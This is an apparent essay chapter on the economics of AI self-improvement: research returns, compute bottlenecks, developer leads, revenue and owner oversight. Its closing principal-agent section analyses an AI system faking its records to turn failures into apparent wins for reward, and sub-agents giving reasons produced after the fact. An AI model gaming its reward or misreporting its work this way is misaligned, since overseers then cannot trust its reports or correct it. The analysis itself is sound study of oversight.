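Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that went into it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets 1.07 by estimating that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. He compares this with 0.83 from the history of chess programs, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and with 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, both by Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above, again with a four-month initial doubling time and *p* = 1.

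| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Range | Each doubling takes | Series ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer | never |
| Cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% less time | 7.5 years |
| Mainly computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% less time | 3 years |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% less time | 2.5 years |
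| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% less time | 14 months |

Every range but the last includes 1, so the data do little to show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Even the central estimates above 1 imply very different outcomes. At 1.07, the acceleration is so gradual that new chips, laws and competitors would probably matter more.

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, also thinks a single number is not enough. In the usual models, a large enough crowd of weak researchers is equal to a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, AI has to take over research tasks that only people could do before, and it also has to use less computing power on the tasks it already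 does. If it takes over too few tasks, research is held back by the work people still have to do. If it takes over many but needs as much computing power for each as before, the developer just spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

To measure how quickly AI takes over tasks, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with 50 percent success. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After crediting a little under half of the time horizon's growth to software, he finds that capability is rising more than three times as fast as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. His range is 0.60 to 8.22 times the required rate, and the acceleration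 would not sustain itself at values below 1. Efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle, as it was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of his simulations.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Comparing the simulations by their rate of efficiency growth is more useful. None of those in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth rate differ about tenfold.

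### Experiments need chips

An AI might think of a thousand improvements to a training method overnight, but finding out which of them work takes computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, better software may leave a developer with more ideas than it can test.

How much this matters depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. If it is above 1, more thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by designing smaller ones or predicting which are worth running. If it is below 1, the shortage sets a limit that no amount of thought can pass. Suppose a developer's AI does 1,000 times as much thinking as its researchers did, with the same chips for experiments, and the two inputs start out equally important:

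| Elasticity | Gain in effective research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, that suggests computing power can substitute for researchers. On this basis, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

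They then tried a version based on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. This may be what matters, because realistic experiments get bigger as the best models do. Computing power has become cheaper, but these experiments have become more expensive. In this version the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version makes an intelligence explosion plausible. In the second, one could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could set it off.

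Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, from four companies, and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The results would be the same for any constant ratio, but a ratio that changed over the years could invalidate the second estimate. The true ratio is unclear. An estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, implies that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

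Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which is between the two estimates. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, not experiments, and including experiments would presumably lower his 49 percent.

New algorithms may also do little good without more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for very large models than for small ones. A developer with fixed computing power might therefore discover excellent methods that it lacks the computing power to use. But perhaps researchers found such methods only because they expected to build larger models, and would look for different methods if chips ran short. Nobody has tested this with an AI that does most of the research.

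### Evidence from the developers

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. One such benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This is impressive progress, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can find new results, which is how a laboratory gets ahead.

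The developers' internal figures are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview chose the next step in a research project better than its researchers did 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

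None of these numbers measures the pace of research. OpenAI's figure measures an input, and it must have started at 1 percent or less, since no share can exceed 100 percent. Lines of code are a kind of output, but writing code is only part of the job, and the parts that don't speed up limit the overall pace, as the one unautomated step did in the ten-step project. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's admission that the limit has already moved to human code review. A company could remove that limit by letting AI review the code, but then nobody at the company would have read it.

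The productivity survey is even weaker evidence. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February, found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the wording and framing of the questions, and noted that people have difficulty judging their own speed. METR's own survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 experiment by some of its researchers found that AI made experienced programmers slower, though with much older tools. But METR also thought the risk report had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it, so its criticism is no reason to dismiss the risk.

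A better measure would list everything researchers do and record how much of each task AI now handles. Anthropic has done this for 378 categories of work, weighted by staff time, but as Tadepalli notes, it publishes only overall shares. Outsiders therefore can't see whether AI has taken over the tasks that determine how fast research goes or just the tedious ones. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a public attempt at such a list. It rates how far current AI automates each of more than sixty tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. Epoch bases the ratings on its own judgement because it doesn't have the companies' records.

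The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three possible futures that Anthropic describes. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. In the second, where Anthropic places itself, AI keeps multiplying what people can do while they still set the direction, so that a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI takes over its own improvement completely.

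### A threshold of 15 percent

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to determine whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if no more researchers or computing power were added from outside. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

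They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which puts *r* at 1. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs twice as much research as the last. From past models, they calculate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To meet the growing need for research, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

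To estimate how close Anthropic might be to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its coding tool in February 2025, when any gain was uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research output by only about half, but the next doubling would need twice as much output. The staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive to reach the threshold.

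This is probably the best available estimate, but it depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ho that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which Anthropic would already have passed. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, especially since developers began running so many coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again.

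The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful help to indispensable. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In August 2025, experts asked by METR gave a 20 percent chance that the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI might be able to build its successor but no faster than people could.

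An acceleration may also be brief or narrow. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even the best AI can only double its speed. AI is likely to start by improving the parts of AI development that are easy to test, and the remaining parts will then limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect the early gains to be greatest in mathematics, games and software, where a computer can check the answer. A developer might therefore have an AI that is very good at speeding up training but not much better than last year's at judging what customers want.

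### "Closing the loop"

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation puts "closing the loop" at the core of its business plan, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the phrase to mean recursive self-improvement. He also reports Anthropic's claim that its business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

This is Mowshowitz's summary of a long legal document in which companies list everything that could go wrong, so one should not treat it as a forecast. A company that needs investors also has a reason to present its research as the key to the industry. Still, exaggerating in a prospectus is legally risky. If Anthropic means what it told investors, its management thinks the lead will go to whichever company automates its research, and would consider it dangerous to hold back while others continued. New shareholders bought their shares after Anthropic disclosed that plan,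 which makes it harder for them to complain about it later.

The prospectus also shows that a real developer's supply of chips is far from fixed, unlike the supply in the Forethought model. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Google, which sells competing models and owns part of Anthropic, is due to receive $111 billion of the cloud spending. If Anthropic's software began to improve much faster than Google's, Anthropic would want more chips to test its ideas, and Google, one of its main suppliers, would have a reason to keep them for itself.

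### How long leads have lasted

A developer gains no lead from faster research if its rivals speed up just as much. The public record suggests that they mostly have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53 percent of the time. Even DeepSeek, at 1,424, would win about 39 percent of its comparisons with Anthropic.

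The leading developer also changes often, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's accounts a lead lasts for months at most. He reported that Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter of 2026, when users were unimpressed with several of its models and liked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that it regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. By the day of its flotation in November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reported that this model matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon one point further back.

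Open models, which developers publish so that anyone can run them, are falling further behind closed ones. Stanford HAI put the best closed model 3.3 percent ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. By November, Mowshowitz called the gap very large and had seen no open model in the same class as Fable. A handful of rich companies have stayed close together while pulling away from everyone else. That is more competition than in the single-firm scenario, but less than in Hanson's, where many firms share the growth.

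Arena voters judge ordinary answers, so these comparisons could miss large differences in models' ability to do AI research. They also leave out any system a developer keeps for internal use, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

Rivals can also copy the leader. If a company sells access to its system, competitors can train their own models on the system's answers. Keeping the system inside the company prevents this but gives up the sales. Someone who stole the weights could have the leader's system within a day, but would also need enough chips to run it. If the best methods work only at very large scale, as Gundlach's results suggest, stolen research notes would also be less useful to a thief with few chips.

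Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Staff numbers at the leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, so at any time at least half of the employees joined within the past year. Some of them presumably came from competitors, and others will leave for them. Automation could help a developer keep its secrets for longer, just as they become more valuable. If AI systems do the research, few people need to know the results, and the systems won't leave for a competitor.

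### What happens to a three-month lead

In this example, two developers have the same number of chips and the same *r*. The leader fully automates its research three months before its rival, each then needs four months for its first doubling, and neither copies the other. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the rival's.

| Months after the leader automates | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
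|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 32 |

The rival is three months behind in every cell. If progress slows, those three months contain less and less improvement, so the lead fades even though the rival never catches up. If progress accelerates, they contain more and more. Cunningham and colleagues have something like this in mind when they warn that companies with nearly equal skill could end up with very unequal power.

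However, the figure of 32 comes from the last few weeks before the series ends, when a small change in any assumption makes a large difference. If the ceiling on software is a million times the starting level (the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range), *r* falls from 1.5 to below 1 after seven doublings, and the gap never gets near 32. The leader then approaches the ceiling, and the rival follows. The lead would be permanent only if the leader had used it in the meantime for something lasting, such as buying up the supply of chips.

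A rival with more chips can also overtake the leader. Suppose the rival has twice as many chips and can do twice as much research with the same software. It covers in three months what took the leader six, so it draws level six months after the leader automated, whatever *r* is, and then pulls ahead. A developer with slightly better researchers but much less computing power should therefore not expect automation to preserve its position.

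Theft helps the rival most late in the race. Stealing the leader's current software at month 3 would close a 1.7-fold gap, while stealing it at month 18, with *r* at 1.5, would close a 32-fold gap. The leader would therefore have strong reason to spend heavily on security and to tell fewer and fewer people how far ahead it was, perhaps keeping this even from its own shareholders.

Owners who want to check their system face a similar calculation, because a three-month pause uses up a three-month lead. If they pause at month 3, they lose a modest advantage. With *r* at 1.5, the same pause at month 18 gives up nearly everything the company has gained. By then the software is thousands of times as efficient as when people last did the research, and the owners most need to know what it is doing.

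## How fast could the system earn money?

A developer has to use its lead in software to earn anything from it. It could charge other people to use the system, which is how real developers make most of their money. It could keep the system to itself and sell what the system produces, as the Omegas did with their films. Or it could give the system money to trade and invest. All three might bring in a great deal very quickly at first, but they run into different limits.

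### Selling access

Selling access to the system is the easiest way to start earning money, because customers work out what to use it for. A developer can sell to accountants without knowing any accountancy. The main drawback is that serving customers takes up chips that could be running experiments, which slows down research.

A developer that grows faster than it planned also has to find chips at short notice. Anthropic relied on $5 billion of computing capacity from short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Such capacity costs the company significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose 47 percent in three months, but an operating profit of $974 million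 became an operating loss of $567 million. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed to the loss.

Prices fall as rivals improve. Anthropic says its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by about $6 billion without price cuts and discounts. In October OpenAI released a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range. A developer with no rivals could charge more, but it would still have to lower its prices to reach people who have less use for the system. Many people will use AI without paying for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. More than a billion others use it free.

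Businesses also take time to trust a new system with important work. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the company's net revenue retention as roughly 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. This growth was extraordinary for a company, but it took a year. If Anthropic's model had become superintelligent over a weekend, its customers would still have needed some months to learn what work they could safely give it. Some of them doubt that they are getting their money's worth even now. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech".

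Some of the revenue may also come from rivals copying the model by training their own on its answers, though Asianet Newsable points out that the prospectus doesn't give a figure for this.

### Making and selling other products

A developer that sells access to the system gets only part of what the system is worth to customers. If a law firm pays $10 for the system to do work that would otherwise cost the firm $100, the developer might earn more by opening its own law firm.

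Every market is limited in size, however. The Omegas reached the limit of paid online tasks in about two days. The film market took longer to fill, but viewers have limited free time, and after a while a new series mostly takes viewers from the studio's other series. The developer can cut its prices, but if a 10 percent cut brings only 5 percent more sales, revenue drops by about 5.5 percent. It then has to enter another market, with its own licences and habits. Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, but for cars, food or houses the developer also needs factories, land and materials, and better designs can't eliminate the time it takes to build them.

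A developer that starts its own businesses may also lose existing customers. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. A law firm that buys access from a developer will start looking for another supplier when that developer opens its own law firm. Anthropic has 11,900 large customers across many industries, so it would struggle to find a profitable business that didn't compete with some of them. A developer far ahead of its rivals could take the risk, because its customers would have no better supplier to switch to.

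### Trading and investing

In Tegmark's story, reprinted in Nautilus, the Omegas first consider making a fortune on the stock market. But new rules on derivatives, introduced after a recent crash, limit what they can do, and they realise that even if they far outperformed other investors, their returns would be much lower than those from selling their own products. Tegmark doesn't explain why, but the arithmetic of trading supports this conclusion.

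Suppose the system correctly works out that a share trading at $90 is worth $100, and that every $10 million it spends on the shares raises the price by $1. If it spends $1 million, it makes a profit of about 11 percent. If it spends $100 million, it drives the price to $100 and makes about $5.4 million, or 5.4 percent. Having $1 billion would not increase that profit, because the system could only spend the other $900 million on shares priced at $100 or more. It therefore has to keep finding new pricing mistakes, and larger ones as its fortune grows.

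Trading has advantages for a developer that is just starting out, because trades settle within days, nobody has to learn to use a product, and the system may need few chips. But people who keep losing to the system can stop trading with it, and its brokers can demand more collateral or close the account. Buying whole companies avoids much of this, though the money then grows only as fast as the companies do. A superintelligence could plausibly make its first billions in the markets, but these limits would slow its growth well before it owned a large part of the world.

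### Counting doublings

A short formula gives the time that steady growth takes to reach a target:

doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ start)

The Omegas were earning $1 million a day by their first Sunday. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day, which is 330,000 times as much. Reaching that level would take a little over 18 doublings, so if the team's income kept doubling every eight hours, it would match world output after about six days.

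Demand rules this out long before the sixth day. For each doubling, the team has to find new sales as large as all its existing ones. A little over three days after the Sunday, ten doublings would bring it to about $1 billion a day, about as much as the world's largest companies. Eight hours later it would need to have doubled its daily sales again, though most of its customers would have been asleep. To get to the end, it would have to receive every dollar that anyone spends on anything.

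The eight-hour doubling time depends on Amazon's customers paying very quickly by business standards. If they paid after 30 days, and the Omegas still doubled their money each time, 18 doublings would take a year and a half. A real developer can avoid this delay by using investors' money instead of waiting for customers to pay. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, nearly five times its revenue for the third quarter.

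Anthropic's revenue went from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, a doubling time of about 5.4 months. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Ten percent of world output is about $12 trillion, or 177 times that, which is seven and a half doublings. At the same pace, Anthropic's revenue would reach that level in about 40 months, near the end of 2029.

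This date isn't credible, because two quarterly growth rates are too few to show which trend will continue. Revenue had grown 144 percent the quarter before, and at that pace the wait would have been 17 months. Extrapolating the slowdown would be just as reasonable. The growth rate fell to about a third of its previous value in one quarter, and if it kept falling by the same proportion each quarter, revenue would level off at around $21 billion a quarter and never reach even a thousandth of world output.

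The comparison also overstates the company's share, because world output counts only the value each firm adds, after subtracting what it buys from others. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, much of it with outside suppliers. $12 trillion is about 40 percent of the American economy. A software company can grow very quickly while it takes over spending on programming tools, but to reach $12 trillion it would have to take over a large part of what the world spends on wages. Someone would then have to build machines for the work that isn't done at a desk.

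### What the developers earn

Anthropic's figures come from its stock market prospectus, which it amended on 2 November 2026. A serious error in the prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits, although auditors normally examine only the annual figures, not the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come mainly from press reports about a presentation to investors on 10 November.

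| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | about $4.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

The 2025 revenues are from Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI's second-quarter figure is an estimate based on its reported growth of around 50 percent. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead by an unknown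 amount. Even so, OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025 but clearly less by the autumn of 2026, and neither company had a superintelligence.

OpenAI expects its revenue growth to slow. The company forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Tripling in a year means doubling every seven and a half months, compared with about five months in the third quarter. The company also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

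Anthropic still has nearly all the money it raised. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that investors had put in $141.1 billion by the end of June and that the company still had about $131.7 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Its reported net loss of about $80 billion for those six months was mostly an accounting charge, taken because the company's notes, which convert into shares, had risen in value.

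The same prospectus lists promises to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure and some as far ahead as 2045. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. It also reports a private sale of $26 billion in shares to Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other companies, alongside the public offering. Together with the cash on hand at the end of September, this gives Anthropic about $239 billion, ignoring fees and anything it has spent since.

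### Research or ordinary work?

A developer with a limited supply of chips has to divide them between customers and its own research. Moving a tenth of its customers' chips to research costs it a tenth of its sales. It recovers those sales only if the research raises what it earns from each chip still serving customers by 11 percent. Rivals who make the same discoveries will soon force it to pass on some of that gain through lower prices. In its prospectus, Anthropic plans to close the loop and assumes that the research is worth the cost.

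Erdil and Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that people in the industry overrate research. American labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and adding public research brings the total to 0.4, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment. The country also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A system that can do human work should therefore earn most of its money outside research.

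They estimate that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. If those ratios held for very large changes, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output, while ten times as much research would raise it by about a third. They concede that research may matter more. Under a higher estimate from other economists, ten times as much research would double output, still well short of the effect of labour.

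Their other argument is about which jobs AI can do first. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for six of fourteen tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The rest require handling samples, running equipment or managing complicated studies. An AI able to do all of that could also do most office jobs and many others. So they expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it fully takes over research, causing visible disruption. They also think AI's self-improvement would probably stall early because it requires experiments. A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, calls the claim "big-if-true", since many people expect an explosion in AI research to come first and an industrial one to follow.

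The evidence on what sells favours Erdil and Barnett so far. Businesses pay for programming, invoices and financial models, and few buy scientific discoveries. But Erdil and Barnett's figures measure what research is worth to a whole economy, including the benefits that go to competitors, while a developer deciding how to use its chips cares about the gains it can keep. A secret improvement to its own system lowers the cost of serving every customer, and ordinary research statistics don't capture that kind of gain.

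Medical science may also be a poor guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Anthropic's most successful product writes software, and Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026. The company could therefore sell customers the same system its researchers used. That makes it easier for one firm to fund its research from sales, and its rivals can do the same.

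### Could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by getting richer, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. It deals mainly with countries and presents its conclusions as tentative.

The argument starts with a change in how economies grow. At present, an economy twice the size of another stays twice the size if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, and growth may get faster as the economy gets bigger. Forethought uses this formula:

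Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Take two economies of size 2 and 1, with *k* at 0.05. After five years they have grown to 4 and 1.33, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After nine years they are at 20 and 1.82, and it is eleven times the size. (The formula breaks down in year ten, when the larger one's output becomes infinite.)

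Trade keeps most leaders from outgrowing the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, and if the leader cuts itself off, the others can outgrow it together. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others on its own. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 percent. Even the 10 percent of world output in the calculation above would therefore not be enough for a company to do this.

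Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle. The leader has to invent everything, while its rivals can buy one of its robots and take it apart to copy it. The leader would also want to sell to them, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside America. An American AI would earn the most by, for example, telling German workers how to build better machines in German factories, and those machines would then be in Germany. A government could forbid such sales to hold other countries back, but its own country would also become poorer, though by less than the others.

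A company can refuse more easily, because one management decides what it sells. Forethought thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by using a short lead in research to buy most of the world's chips. Then it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not afford to buy a majority. It would have to start with a smaller amount that could build copies of itself.

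Forethought generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of such capital and nine months to grow it. If the capital doubles every month, it is worth $512 trillion at the end. But Forethought itself estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work, in which case the company would need nearly nine years to reach that value. According to a later note on the essay, faster doubling is more plausible because the AI would by then be much more capable after an explosion of software progress.

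Anthropic's $239 billion would have to double almost eleven times to reach $400 trillion, even if the company could spend all of it on factories that reproduce themselves. No developer is close to having a monopoly, since leads in 2026 lasted months at most. A company that wanted to outgrow the world would also have to give up much of the fast income described earlier, because selling its best technology lets others copy it.

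### When income becomes power

Revenue is a poor measure of what owners can do with their money. By late 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend far more than it earned, and it can't cancel most of its cloud deals. The Los Angeles Times lists commitments of $120.5 billion to an AI subsidiary of SpaceX, $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. These contracts restrain the company, since it has to keep selling to pay for them, but they also give it some protection if a supplier such as Google would rather keep the chips.

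A developer in this position can't easily keep its best system for internal use, as OpenBrain does. It can't easily switch the system off either, because it would still have bills to pay. How long it could pause depends more on its cash than on its revenue. With $239 billion, Anthropic could in principle keep spending at the third quarter's rate for more than three years without earning anything, though its bills will probably grow as new data centres open. Its owners could therefore afford a long pause to examine a system they didn't trust. OpenAI would have to persuade its investors to pay for one while it was already losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned.

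Customers restrain a company when they can leave and their leaving would hurt it. In 2025, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and either could have done real damage by leaving. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together provided a quarter, and none provided as much as a tenth. No single customer has much influence over the company any more, although thousands leaving together could still hurt it.

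Customers can leave a developer easily only while rivals sell something nearly as good. If one developer pulled well ahead, a business that left would lose to competitors that had stayed, and a hospital or ministry that had let its staff go might be unable to leave for some months. The developer could then raise its prices or ask for other things, such as access to data or support in dealing with regulators. It might have this leverage while its revenue was still well under 1 percent of world output.

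## Can owners check and stop what the system does for them?

A developer whose customers couldn't leave would have many ways to raise its income, some of them illegal or ruinous in the long run, and its owners might see only the income. To stay in charge, they have to learn what the system is doing while they can still change it. Economists have studied a version of this problem among people since the 1970s, and since 2025 several groups have let AI systems run small businesses to see how the systems behave.

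### A manager nobody can watch

Suppose an owner hires a manager to win a contract. If he coasts, he has a 60 percent chance of winning. If he works hard, the chance rises to 90 percent, but he dislikes the extra effort as much as losing $10. The owner sees only whether he won, and she can't fine him for losing.

If she could watch him, she would pay him $10 to work hard. Since she can't, she has to offer a bonus for winning, and it must be large enough to make hard work the better choice for him:

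0.9 × bonus − 10 ≥ 0.6 × bonus

The smallest bonus that does this is 10 ÷ 0.3, or about $33.33. He earns it nine times out of ten, so he gets $30 on average for effort that costs him $10. The other $20 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the cost of its work because its principal can't fully observe that work.

The owner can lose out even when she pays no rent. Hard work raises the average return on a $50 contract by $15 and costs him only $10, so both could gain from it. But she would have to pay $30 to get it, so she offers no bonus and he doesn't work hard. The bonus is worth paying only if the contract is worth more than $100.

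Inspecting his work would reduce the rent, and a perfect inspection would be worth up to $20 to her. Being able to fine him would work just as well. With a bonus of $13.33 for winning and a fine of $20 for losing, he would still have enough reason to work hard, and he would average exactly $10. The rent also depends on how clearly the result reflects his effort. If coasting never won the contract, a bonus of $11.11 would be enough and he would earn no rent.

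Economists call this kind of hidden action moral hazard. They call it adverse selection when the agent hides something about itself before the principal hires it, much as a used-car seller hides a car's faults before the sale. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that both occur when one AI system supervises others. The supervisor doesn't see everything its sub-agents have read, their internal numbers are hard to interpret, and the reasons they give for a decision may have been produced afterwards. The owners of a superintelligence would have both problems too, since its goals and many of its actions would be hidden from them.

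### What changes when the agent is an AI

An AI system isn't paid, so the closest thing it has to a bonus is the reward it receives in training. That reward has the same weakness as a bonus, because trainers can reward only what they observe. A system that keeps the company's records may also be able to change what they observe. Suppose the manager could do something similar, spending $1 of effort to make a lost contract look like a win. With the $33.33 bonus, working hard and reporting honestly leaves him $20 ahead on average, while coasting and faking the failures leaves him almost $33 ahead. A bigger bonus doesn't help, because he would also collect it for the contracts he faked.

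Copies of one AI system share its faults, so a second copy is a poor auditor of the first. Copying might still help the owners keep rents down. Good human managers can demand more when they are scarce, but a developer can run a thousand copies of a good system and never has to train a successor. Competition between different AI systems could push rents down further.

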